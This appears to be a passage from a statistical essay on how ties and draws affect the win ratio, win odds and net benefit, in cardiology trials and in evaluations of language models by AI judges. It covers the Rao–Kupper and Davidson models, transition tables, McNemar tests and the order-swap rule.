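Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, argue that ignoring ties exaggerates a treatment's effect. Their main example is TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device that repairs a leaking heart valve. It had 11,348 wins (roughly 37%), 11,634 ties (38%) and 7,643 losses (25%). The win ratio was 1.48, but the win odds were 1.28. In PARADISE-MI, a drug trial in which about 71% of pairs tied, the two figures were 1.17 and 1.05. Ajufo and colleagues add that ties matter most in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at least about as good as an existing one. In those trials, the win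 ratio leaves out ties that may be evidence of success.

Brunner (2020), in *The Success-Odds*, makes a more technical case for splitting ties, a practice he traces to a 1955 extension of a standard rank test. ("Success odds" is his name for the win odds.) He compares two invented groups of five patients, which gives 25 pairs, and then rounds the measurements more and more coarsely:

| Measurement | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win ratio | Win odds |
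|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decimal place | 17 | 0 | 8 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| Whole numbers | 15 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| Coarser | 14 | 6 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.125 |
| Coarsest | 9 | 16 | 0 | infinite | 2.125 |

A less precise measurement raises the treatment's win ratio, an effect Brunner calls counterintuitive and open to manipulation. In another example, one treatment succeeds in 82.1% of patients and the other in 60%, while in a second comparison the rates are 99% and 97%. The win ratio is 3.06 in both comparisons, but the win odds are 1.57 in the first and 1.04 in the second.

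The rounding example is less general than it looks, because Brunner chose the numbers so that each step removed as many wins as losses. This leaves W − L, and therefore the win odds, unchanged. If ties instead replace the same fraction of wins and of losses, the win ratio stays fixed and the win odds move towards 1.

If an AI judge calls draws between answers of nearly equal quality, those draws would replace wins and losses in roughly equal numbers, so the win odds and the expected win rate would be the more stable measures. If the judge sometimes picks whichever answer comes first, regardless of quality, draws would replace wins and losses in equal proportions, so the win ratio would be more stable.

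Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), who defend the win ratio in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, recommend reporting the net benefit beside it, on the principle that a relative measure always needs an absolute one. In PARTNER, a trial of heart valve replacement in very ill patients, the win ratio was 1.87 and the net benefit 26.8 points. In EMPEROR-Preserved, a drug trial in which most patients neither died of heart disease nor went to hospital with heart failure, the win ratio was 1.25 but the net benefit was only 1.9 points. Pocock and colleagues advise against the win odds, which they feel "lacks insight". The win ratio does have a plainer meaning. In PARTNER, it means that treated patients won 65% of the pairs that had a winner. But the win odds carry exactly the same information as the net benefit, so this part of the dispute is about presentation.

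Another response to ties is to break them. Kronthaler and colleagues suggest adding a continuous measurement at the end of the list of outcomes, which leaves few ties and can make a trial more sensitive. *Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (McCoy, Leopold and colleagues, 2026) shows that each outcome's contribution to the net benefit is its lead of wins over losses multiplied by the share of pairs that tied on every earlier outcome. The tie-breaker, though the least important outcome, can therefore dominate the result when pairs often tie on the others.

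In TRILUMINATE, wins exceeded losses by 3,705 pairs overall. Death or further valve surgery contributed a lead of 240, hospital admissions a deficit of 923, and a quality-of-life questionnaire, last on the list, a lead of 4,388. The patients knew whether they had received the device, so some of that last lead may be a placebo effect. An evaluator who settled draws by asking which answer had the better tone would run a similar risk. With 55% of comparisons drawn, as for Nash-MD, tone would decide more of the result than the original question.

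The net benefit and the win ratio, which Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting together, have an advantage over any single score because the two usually determine the win, draw and loss rates. Dividing the net benefit by the win ratio minus 1 gives the loss rate, and the other two follow. For PARTNER this gives about 58% wins, 12% ties and 31% losses, which agrees with the published 11.7% of ties. For EMPEROR-Preserved it gives about 83% ties, but the article reports 75.6%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The method fails when wins and losses are equal, and rounding makes it inaccurate when they are close. Best-of-Nash's rounded win ratio of 1.04 and net benefit of 1.0 point give a loss rate of 25%, but the actual rate was 28%. Publishing the win, draw and loss rates avoids the problem and lets readers apply whichever weight they prefer.

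## What a rise in draws implies about answer quality

When a policy's losses become draws, its answers may have improved slightly on every prompt or greatly on the few prompts where they were worst, or the judge may have found more of the pairs hard to tell apart. Statisticians have modelled ties in paired comparisons since the 1950s, and their standard model uses win, draw and loss rates to estimate how good a policy's answers are relative to its opponent's. Applied to the HelpSteer2 results, this statistical model suggests that fine-tuning improved the average answer. It also shows that if every answer had improved by the same amount, most of the gain would still have come from fewer losses.

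### A draw as a gap too small to notice

The *quality gap* is the difference in quality between the policy's answer and the opponent's, as the judge would perceive it. Nobody observes it directly. The judge reports only an outcome, which depends on the gap and on a *draw threshold* t:

- The policy wins if the gap is above t.
- It loses if the gap is below −t.
- Otherwise the comparison is a draw.

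*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) introduces this rule because forbidding ties amounts to assuming that the judge can perceive every difference, however small.

Under this rule, A can draw with B, and B with C, while A beats C. If the threshold is 1 and the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.7, the gap between A and C is 1.4. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) lists this pattern among the contradictions that make AI judges' rankings unstable, but a consistent judge with a threshold would produce it too.

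The HelpSteer2 judge could not call a tie, but swapping the order of the answers can lead to the same rule. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) notes that statisticians usually treat an advantage from order, such as playing White in chess, as a fixed amount added to one side. Suppose the judge adds such a bonus to whichever answer comes first and then picks the higher total. The policy's answer wins in both positions only if it leads by more than the bonus, and loses in both only if it trails by more than the bonus. Any smaller gap gives contradictory verdicts, which count as a draw, so the draw threshold equals the size of the judge's position bias.

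Hosseini and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0, which makes it give its most probable reply each time. This removes most of the randomness that could cause contradictory verdicts. But a real judge's position bias may vary from pair to pair.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for ties, but two extensions add them.

Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, uses a threshold. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, they reasoned that a judge may declare a tie because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. For an answer with score a against one with score b, the formula is:

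P(win) = e^a / (e^a + ν e^b)

P(loss) = e^b / (ν e^a + e^b)

P(draw) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)

Here ν equals e^t, where t is the draw threshold. When t is 0, ν is 1 and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The gap follows a logistic distribution centered on a − b. This distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.

Davidson's formula, from 1970, starts from a different assumption: the ratio of wins to losses should be e^a / e^b, however many draws there are. Davidson also wanted the probability of a draw to be proportional to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities, which is the square root of their product. This gives:

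P(win) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + ν√(e^a e^b))

P(draw) = ν√(e^a e^b) / (e^a + e^b + ν√(e^a e^b))

The loss formula has e^b in its numerator. In this version, ν makes draws more or less common, and setting it to 0 rules them out.

Suppose e^a is twice e^b, and set ν in each formula so that two equally good answers would draw half the time. The Rao–Kupper formula (with ν = 3) gives about 40% wins, 46% draws and 14% losses, while Davidson's (with ν = 2) gives about 34%, 49% and 17%. The ratio of wins to losses is 2.8 under Rao–Kupper and exactly 2 under Davidson. This difference matters to the dispute about discarding draws. If Davidson's assumptions hold, the win ratio used in clinical trials measures relative strength directly, but if draws come from a threshold, as in Rao–Kupper, discarding them exaggerates the stronger side's lead.

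Both formulas use the same draw parameter for all pairs of competitors, which is often too rigid. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both formulas to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and the errors on ties exceeded 10%. When they let the parameter vary from pair to pair, the errors fell about a hundredfold.

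The HelpSteer2 results show a similar problem. In Davidson's formula, ν equals D/√(WL), which is 1.8 for the base policy and 2.6 for Nash-MD. A model therefore seems to need two adjustable numbers to describe both policies.

### Recovering the average gap and its spread

A natural choice is a normal distribution for the gap, with average μ and standard deviation σ, called the *spread* here. The idea that a comparison has both an average and a spread goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which covers judges who are not allowed to call two things equal. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) traces the version with ties to Glenn and David in 1960. Agresti's own model uses the same spread for every pair, but here each policy has its own.

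In the formula that Ameli and colleagues use, the square of the spread is the variance of one side's answer quality plus the variance of the other's, minus twice their covariance. The spread is therefore small if the quality of both sides' answers varies little, or if both sides tend to do well on the same prompts.

Only two of the win, draw and loss rates are independent, because the three add up to 100%. Those two are enough to find μ and σ if both are measured in units of the draw threshold. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The calculation has four steps.

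1. Write the win and loss rates in terms of the model. The policy wins when the gap is above 1 and loses when it is below −1, so W = Φ((μ − 1)/σ) and L = Φ((−1 − μ)/σ).
2. Look up the values of z that match the two rates. Call them a = Φ⁻¹(W) and b = Φ⁻¹(L), so a = (μ − 1)/σ and b = (−1 − μ)/σ.
3. Add them. The averages cancel, leaving a + b = −2/σ, so σ = −2/(a + b).
4. Subtract them. This leaves a − b = 2μ/σ, so μ = σ(a − b)/2.

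For the base policy, W is 13.0% and L is 44.7%, so a = −1.126 and b = −0.133. The spread is then 2/1.259 = 1.59, and the average gap is 1.59 × (−0.993)/2 = −0.79. On average, the base policy's answers were worse than the reference answers by about four-fifths of the smallest difference that would decide a comparison.

Hosseini and colleagues did not fit this model. The table applies the four steps to their results. The standard errors in brackets assume 100 comparisons per policy.

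| Policy | Win/draw/loss | Average gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13.0/42.3/44.7 | −0.79 (0.19) | 1.59 (0.21) |
| Nash-MD | 14.0/55.0/31.0 | −0.37 (0.14) | 1.27 (0.14) |
| Best-of-Nash | 29.0/43.0/28.0 | 0.03 (0.20) | 1.76 (0.23) |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 33.0/38.0/29.0 | 0.11 (0.23) | 2.01 (0.28) |

The expected win rate combines the average gap and the spread into one number, so different policies can get the same score. Nash-MD's 41.5% comes from an average gap of −0.37 and a spread of 1.27. A policy with an average gap of −0.68 and a spread of 3 would also score 41.5%, with win/draw/loss rates of roughly 29/25/46. On average, that policy would be nearly as far behind the reference answers as the base is, but it would score higher than the base because its larger spread produces more wins.

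Using a normal distribution instead of a logistic one makes little difference. Bradley (1982) reports in *Paired Comparisons* that the two "give very similar results in applications". Agresti fitted both to results from a test in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, and both fitted well. On the HelpSteer2 results, the logistic version gives average gaps within 0.02 of those in the table. Its spreads are 8% to 12% larger but rank in the same order.

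### Testing the claim of no real improvement

Nash-MD's outright win rate rose by only a point, but under the model the average gap rose from −0.79 to −0.37, closing about half the distance to the reference answers. This rise of 0.42 has a standard error of 0.24, so it is about 1.8 standard errors from zero. The evidence that fine-tuning improved the answers is suggestive but not conclusive, much like the evidence for the gain in expected win rate.

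It helps to ask what an even improvement would have looked like. Suppose fine-tuning had raised every gap by the same amount, leaving the spread at 1.59, until the expected win rate reached 41.5%. This takes a rise of 0.37 and gives these rates:

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| Base with an even improvement | 18.6% | 45.7% | 35.7% |
| Nash-MD as measured | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% |

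Even here, losses fall by 9.0 points and wins rise by 5.6, so fewer losses account for 62% of the gain. This is because the base starts well behind. About 1.9 times as many of its comparisons lie close to the line between a loss and a draw as lie close to the line between a draw and a win, so a small improvement turns more losses into draws than draws into wins. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas give almost the same prediction, with 18.2% and 18.8% wins.

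A larger improvement brings more comparisons up to the second line, where draws become wins. If every gap rose by the same amount until the expected win rate reached Best-of-Nash's 50.5%, there would be about 27% wins, 47% draws and 26% losses. Best-of-Nash had 29%, 43% and 28%, so an even improvement describes its result well. Part of the contrast between the two methods exists because Best-of-Nash improved the answers more.

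Nash-MD had 4.6 points fewer wins and 9.3 points more draws than expected if all answers had improved equally. In the statistical model, this difference comes from Nash-MD's narrower spread. If the narrowing is real, fine-tuning improved the weakest answers most and made large leads over the reference answers rarer. The estimated share of comparisons in which the policy trails by more than two thresholds is 22% for the base, 10% for Nash-MD, 12% for Best-of-Nash and 15% for Nash Mirror Descent. By this estimate, Nash-MD was at least as good as the other two methods at avoiding clearly worse answers, but the figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

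The narrowing could also be chance. A policy with a true win rate of 18.6% would win 14 or fewer of 100 comparisons about 15% of the time. The draw rate is harder to attribute to chance because it is 1.9 standard errors above the prediction, but the prediction depends on the base policy's measured rates, which are also uncertain. With both sources of error included, the two spreads differ by 0.32 with a standard error of 0.25, or about 1.3 standard errors. The difference would be about 1.7 standard errors if the base's rates came from 300 independent comparisons. With the other version of the Nash-MD result, 11/59/30, the spread is 1.14 and the difference is about 1.9 standard errors.

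None of this shows that the improvement was even. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, warns against treating two algorithms as equivalent just because a test found no significant difference, since the sample may have been too small. The same caution applies here, because if the true spreads are 1.59 and 1.27, an experiment would need nearly 500 comparisons per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

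### How the opponent changes the picture

Wins were scarce before and after fine-tuning because the reference answers were better than the base policy's. A different opponent would have given different rates for the same two policies. In the model, a weaker opponent raises both average gaps by the same amount. The table shows the resulting rates if the spreads stay the same, with the opponent's strength measured in draw thresholds.

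| Opponent | Base policy | Nash-MD | Change in wins | Change in losses | Gain in EWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger by 1 | 4.0/27.0/69.0 | 3.1/35.4/61.5 | −0.9 | −7.5 | +3.3 |
| The reference answers | 13.0/42.3/44.7 | 14.0/55.0/31.0 | +1.0 | −13.7 | +7.4 |
| Weaker by 1 | 31.0/46.7/22.3 | 38.5/51.5/10.0 | +7.5 | −12.3 | +9.9 |
| Weaker by 2 | 55.3/36.5/8.2 | 69.0/29.1/1.9 | +13.7 | −6.3 | +10.0 |

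Against the weakest of these opponents, fine-tuning would have raised the outright win rate by nearly 14 points, and fewer losses would have accounted for less than a third of the gain. Against the strongest, it would have slightly lowered the win rate. The finding that Nash-MD turned losses into draws therefore partly reflects the reference answers. To test whether a method can produce wins, an evaluator should use an opponent that the base policy already beats fairly often.

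These figures assume that a new opponent differs only in strength. Its answers could also be more varied, or good on different prompts, and either would change the spread. The model also puts all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences. Huang and colleagues note that such preferences make rankings depend on the choice of opponent. Nash methods are meant to handle these preferences, so their evaluators have particular reason to test against a second opponent rather than rely on calculations like these.

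### Where the model fails

The model has two unknowns and is fitted to two independent rates, so it can reproduce almost any result exactly, and a perfect fit is not evidence that its assumptions hold.

The estimate of the average gap depends most on the assumption that gaps follow a symmetric bell curve. They may be skewed, for instance if a small model usually writes acceptable answers but occasionally produces nonsense. Suppose the only effect of fine-tuning was to turn 13.7% of comparisons from losses into draws. The average would rise by only 0.03 if those gaps moved from −1.1 to −0.9, but by about 0.7 if they moved from −5 to 0, and the win, draw and loss rates would be the same in both cases. The estimate of 0.42 lies between these values because of the assumed bell curve.

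The threshold may also change. The rates determine only the ratio of the spread to the threshold, so a narrower spread looks the same as a wider threshold. Nash-MD's result would also fit an unchanged spread and a threshold that grew by 25%, perhaps because the judge found the fine-tuned model's answers harder to tell apart from the reference answers. The average gap would then have risen from −0.79 to −0.46 in the original units, a smaller improvement than if the threshold had stayed fixed.

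Thresholds can also differ between prompts. A judge may notice a small error in arithmetic but need a large difference to prefer one poem to another. If the threshold were 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the rest, a policy with the same average quality as its opponent and the same spread as the base would win about 27% of comparisons instead of 26%. The variation causes a larger error if a method mainly improves answers to prompts with wide thresholds. Many of those improvements would then end as draws, and the model's estimate of the spread would be too narrow.

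In chess, the chance of a draw may depend on how strong the players are as well as on the gap between them. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) presents a model in which stronger pairs can draw more often and applies it to games from the US Chess Open. Draws between language models could likewise become more common as a policy improves, since two good answers to a factual question may both be correct. This alone does not explain the HelpSteer2 results, because Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent scored higher than Nash-MD and drew less often.

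The most serious problem would be if draws didn't depend on how close the two answers were in quality. If the judge sometimes picked by position regardless of quality, and otherwise always chose the better answer, there would be no closeness threshold for a draw, and the draw rate would measure only how often the judge ignored quality. Only the comparisons with a winner would then be evidence about quality. Nash-MD still did better than the base in those, but by only about one standard error.

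## Tracking the same prompts before and after alignment

The claim that Nash-MD's gain came largely from losses turning into draws is about individual prompts, but the overall rates that Hosseini and colleagues report could also occur if no loss became a draw.

### Two accounts of the same result

A transition table shows how each prompt's result changed. The rows below are the base policy's results, the columns are the fine-tuned policy's, and each cell is a percentage of all prompts. The totals are measured, but the values in the individual cells are invented.

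In the no-setback table, 13.7% of prompts go from a loss to a draw, 1.0% go from a draw to a win, and the rest stay the same.

| Base policy | Win after | Draw after | Loss after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Draw | 1.0 | 41.3 | 0 | 42.3 |
| Loss | 0 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 44.7 |
| Total | 14.0 | 55.0 | 31.0 | 100 |

In the mixed table, 13.7% of prompts go from a loss to a win and 0.3% from a draw to a win. Every prompt the base policy won becomes a draw.

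| Base policy | Win after | Draw after | Loss after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Draw | 0.3 | 42.0 | 0 | 42.3 |
| Loss | 13.7 | 0 | 31.0 | 44.7 |
| Total | 14.0 | 55.0 | 31.0 | 100 |

The expected win rate rises by 7.35 points in both tables. But in the mixed table, fine-tuning produces wins on 14% of prompts where the base had none, and loses the lead the base had on 13% of prompts. Someone who used the base policy mainly for that 13% would be worse off after fine-tuning.

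### What the totals can establish

The totals do set limits on each cell. Let r be the base policy's total for one result and c the fine-tuned policy's total for another. The share of prompts that moved from the first result to the second can't exceed either total. It also can't be too small, because only 100% − c of the prompts are available for the other results. So:

max(0, r + c − 100%) ≤ share that moved ≤ min(r, c).

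For losses that became draws, r is 44.7% and c is 55.0%. These sum to 99.7%, so the lower limit is zero. It is zero for the other eight cells too. The upper limits are:

| Base policy | Win after | Draw after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Draw | 14.0 | 42.3 | 31.0 |
| Loss | 14.0 | 44.7 | 31.0 |

Anything from none to all of the base policy's losses could therefore have become draws. With the other version of the Nash-MD result, 11/59/30, the lower limit is 44.7 + 59.0 − 100 = 3.7%, so at least 3.7% of prompts must have changed from losses to draws. The lower limit is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, which is most likely when draws are very common.

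Some combinations of cells have tighter limits. The loss rate fell by 13.7 points, so at least 13.7% of prompts must have moved from a loss to something better. Overall, between 13.7% and 58.7% of prompts got a better result, and between 0% and 44.0% got a worse one.

Medical statisticians face a harder version of this problem. Even and Josse (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Win Ratio* that a trial can't show what share of patients would do better with a treatment than without it, because no patient has both outcomes. A treatment can even win most comparisons between randomly paired patients while helping only a minority. For some kinds of outcome, researchers can at least calculate limits on the share who would benefit, like the limits above. An evaluator of language models can go further by giving the same prompt to both policies.

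### When subgroups move in different directions

Pooling different kinds of prompts can also make losses appear to turn into draws. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) provides an example. It compares two ways of learning from demonstrations, in this case answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for either an adult or a child.

One method is ordinary SFT on the demonstrations. The other, PARED, uses them to build a reward. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers using eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the answer's length, and five numbers describing its topics. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that the classifier rates as likely demonstrations. PARED refits the classifier as the policy changes, so the policy can't keep exploiting an outdated reward.

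Both methods started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which also served as the opponent. An AI judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, using 400 prompts per audience, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the counts for training with 500 demonstrations, in the paper's order of wins, losses and ties.

| Audience | Method | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | SFT | 362 | 263 | 175 |
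| Both | PARED | 381 | 209 | 210 |
| Adult | SFT | 144 | 163 | 93 |
| Adult | PARED | 204 | 95 | 101 |
| Child | SFT | 218 | 100 | 82 |
| Child | PARED | 177 | 114 | 109 |

For adults, PARED has 68 fewer losses than SFT, 60 more wins and 8 more ties, so losses seem to have become mostly wins. For children, it has 41 fewer wins, 27 more ties and 14 more losses, so it did worse than SFT. Combining the two audiences gives 54 fewer losses, 35 more ties and 19 more wins, which makes it look as if most of the missing losses became ties.

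With half credit for ties, PARED leads SFT by 4.6 points overall, leading by 16.0 points for adults but trailing by 6.9 for children. If the two methods' results are treated as independent samples, the lead for adults is more than 5 standard errors and the deficit for children about 2.3, so the deficit is probably real too. Wiliński and colleagues write that PARED's gains hold for both audiences, which is true of its gains over the starting model but not over SFT in this comparison.

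Separating the audiences also narrows what could have happened on individual prompts. Based on the pooled counts alone, PARED could have done at least as well as SFT on every prompt. The children's counts rule this out, since at least 41 prompts that SFT won must have been ties or losses for PARED. But the counts for each audience are still totals, so they could hide further opposite changes, for example between factual questions and requests for advice.

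A similar pooled result can come from more uniform changes across audiences. When PARED training started from the SFT model instead, pooled losses also fell, from 263 to 209, but this time each audience had fewer losses, more wins and more ties.

### Testing a change on shared prompts

If the evaluator keeps each prompt's results, several standard tests can compare the two policies. The simplest is the sign test. It counts the prompts with a better result after alignment (b) and those with a worse one (c), and ignores the rest. If alignment made no difference, each changed prompt would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For large samples, the test statistic is

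z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Matsouaka and Coles (2020), in *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit*, derive this statistic for matched pairs of patients and show that it equals McNemar's test, the usual test for a yes-or-no outcome measured twice. For small samples, the coin-toss probabilities can be computed exactly.

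McNemar's test can also test one rate at a time. To test the loss rate, for example, the evaluator compares the number of prompts that stopped being losses with the number that became losses. The Stuart–Maxwell test extends this to all three rates at once. To test the expected win rate, the evaluator scores each prompt with half credit for a draw, then divides the average change in score by its standard error.

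The two transition tables show that these tests answer different questions. The figures below are based on an assumed total of 100 prompts, with each cell rounded to a whole prompt. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the answer were no.

| Test | Question | No-setback table | Mixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Did more prompts improve than get worse? | 15 against 0, p = 0.00006 | 14 against 13, p = 1 |
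| McNemar, losses | Did the loss rate change? | 14 against 0, p = 0.0001 | 14 against 0, p = 0.0001 |
| McNemar, wins | Did the win rate change? | 1 against 0, p = 1 | 14 against 13, p = 1 |
| Stuart–Maxwell | Did any rate change? | p = 0.0006 | p = 0.000001 |
| Average difference | Did the expected win rate change? | +7.5 points, standard error 1.8 | +7.5 points, standard error 4.1 |

The sign test detects no gain in the mixed table because it counts a move from loss to win the same as a move from win to draw. The average difference gives the first move twice the weight, so it shows a gain, though a doubtful one. In the no-setback table, the same gain is more than 4 standard errors. The standard error of about 4.7 points for Nash-MD came from treating the two policies as separate samples, so the evidence in the real experiment could be much stronger than it looks or hardly stronger.

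A bootstrap can give a confidence interval for a quantity that has no ready-made test, such as the share of a gain that comes from fewer losses. It draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the quantity. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. All the results for a prompt must stay together in each draw, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice evaluation, follows this practice with 10,000 resamples. It also reports how many questions each method "fixed" and "broke" compared with answering directly, and applies exact McNemar tests to those counts.

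*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard. Testing accuracy with McNemar's test, which pairs the two models' results on each prompt, reduced the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15 compared with treating the results as separate samples. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size displayed.

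### Transitions that come from random sampling

Because the policy samples its answers at random, a prompt's result can change even if the policy doesn't. (The judge's own unstable verdicts add to this.)

Suppose that on every prompt the base policy had a 13.0% chance of winning, a 42.3% chance of drawing and a 44.7% chance of losing. If an evaluator ran it twice, 0.447 × 0.423 = 18.9% of prompts would go from a loss to a draw, and the same share would go from a draw to a loss. About 60% of prompts would change their result. At the other extreme, if each prompt always gave the same result, nothing would change. Real prompts lie between these extremes, but the example shows that a transition table with 13.7% of prompts moving from losses to draws would not by itself be evidence that fine-tuning caused the change.

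Multiple-choice tests have the same problem with lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to show 25% forgetting. Harmon and colleagues therefore estimate how many changes guessing would produce and subtract them. Judged comparisons have no such simple formula, but an evaluator can measure the effect by generating fresh answers from the base policy in two separate runs and building a transition table from them. Only changes beyond those in that table need to be explained by alignment.

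Looking only at the prompts that the base policy lost makes the problem worse. Some of those losses were bad luck, so results on the same prompts will improve on average next time, even if the policy doesn't change. An evaluator who wants to follow the lost prompts should use one set of base answers to choose them and a second set to measure the base policy's results on them.

Sampling several answers per prompt shows more clearly whether losses turned into draws. If the base policy's ten answers to a prompt yield 2 wins, 2 draws and 6 losses, and the aligned policy's yield 2 wins, 6 draws and 2 losses, then losses probably did turn into draws on that prompt. With 100 prompts, two policies, ten answers each and both orders, this takes 4,000 judgments, compared with 400 for one answer each. Ten answers still leave much uncertainty about any one prompt. If the chance of a loss is 50% before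 and after alignment, the difference between the two measured loss rates has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. These errors largely average out over many prompts.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in the answers adds more noise than the choice of questions in most evaluations, so averaging over several answers is especially useful. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming tasks. If the analysis ignores that the models share tasks, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Comparing the models task by task lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

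### Answers that get worse after an update

The best evidence on how often responses to individual prompts get worse comes from tests with right and wrong answers. A *negative flip* occurs when an old model answers a question correctly and its replacement gets it wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of the old model's correct answers that flip. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that some researchers also use negative flips to measure damage from preference alignment.

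Negative flips are common even when a new model is clearly better overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of open models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. Depending on the update, the old model had solved 43 to 125 of the HumanEval tasks included in the analysis, and the new one failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every case. On MBPP, a larger set of programming tasks, the new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks the old one had solved. The old model's confidence in a HumanEval answer poorly predicted whether the new model would fail the task, so the failures were not simply tasks the old model had barely solved.

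Sheng and Lu used one answer per task, generated by always choosing the most probable next word. This removes random sampling, but a tiny change in the model can still change a borderline answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, addressed this by collecting ten answers from each model to each of 2,000 exam questions. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. This 2.8-point gain was the net result of large changes in both directions. By his criterion, Qwen 3 did reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%.

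His criterion is lenient for questions of medium difficulty. For the Qwen models, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as a change, and a model that answers a question correctly half the time would differ by at least that much between two runs about half the time. But 84% of the 560 questions that changed did so by at least four answers in ten, and these questions make up about 24% of the whole test. The sign test on the 306 improvements and 254 deteriorations gives z = 52/√560 = 2.2, so the surplus of improvements is probably not due to chance.

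Cacioli also checked how well single answers would have identified the changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten answers. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably. The number missed may be larger, because the paper gives a higher total for changed questions elsewhere. A transition table built from single answers can include false changes and omit real ones.

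Setbacks also accumulate within a single training run. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning stopped gaining accuracy after about 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. When training returned to problems the model had solved on every earlier attempt, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) included at least one failure. Some of these failures are expected, since a model that solves a problem 95% of the time would still get 16 attempts in a row right 44% of the time. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also finds questions that a model alternately solves and fails from one saved version to the next.

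Given these results, the no-setback table is unlikely to describe Nash-MD, because its responses to some prompts almost certainly got worse. The mixed table is also unlikely, since it requires fine-tuning to remove the policy's lead on every prompt where it had one. Setbacks may be rarer after one epoch of fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the base policy than between two releases of a model. Right-or-wrong tests have no draws, so they can't show how many losses would become draws rather than wins. The judge's verdicts on each HelpSteer2 prompt would give a first answer, and Hosseini and colleagues must have had them to calculate the totals.

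## Experiments on AI judges: where draws come from

Every draw in the HelpSteer2 experiment was a pair of contradictory verdicts. Other evaluations get draws in other ways, and the same two answers can draw under one method and have a clear winner under another. Draws have four main sources:

- The judge declares a tie, if the prompt allows it.
- The judge contradicts itself after an order swap.
- The judge scores each answer separately and the two scores coincide.
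- The answers are nearly identical, which leaves any judge little to choose between.

Draws can come from nearly identical answers, but also from declared ties, contradictory verdicts and equal scores. These last three depend on the judge and how the evaluator uses it, and they can occur even when one answer is clearly better.

Software can add a few more draws. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, records a tie when the judge's reply is still unreadable after a second attempt. Such replies are usually rare, but in a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* about 24% of one judge's replies were unreadable until the author enforced a fixed format.

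### The order-swap rule since 2023

The rule that contradictory verdicts count as a draw goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which introduced the MT-Bench chatbot test. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then showed the two similar answers to several AI judges in both orders. All the judges had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. To address this, the paper proposed judging each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

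*JudgeLM* (2023) soon objected that judging each pair in both orders doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable, and instead trained a judge on pairs in both orders. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) gives the usual defence, that a contradiction means the judge can't confidently tell which answer is better. This defence treats a draw as a near match rather than the measurement fault implied by *JudgeLM*'s objection.

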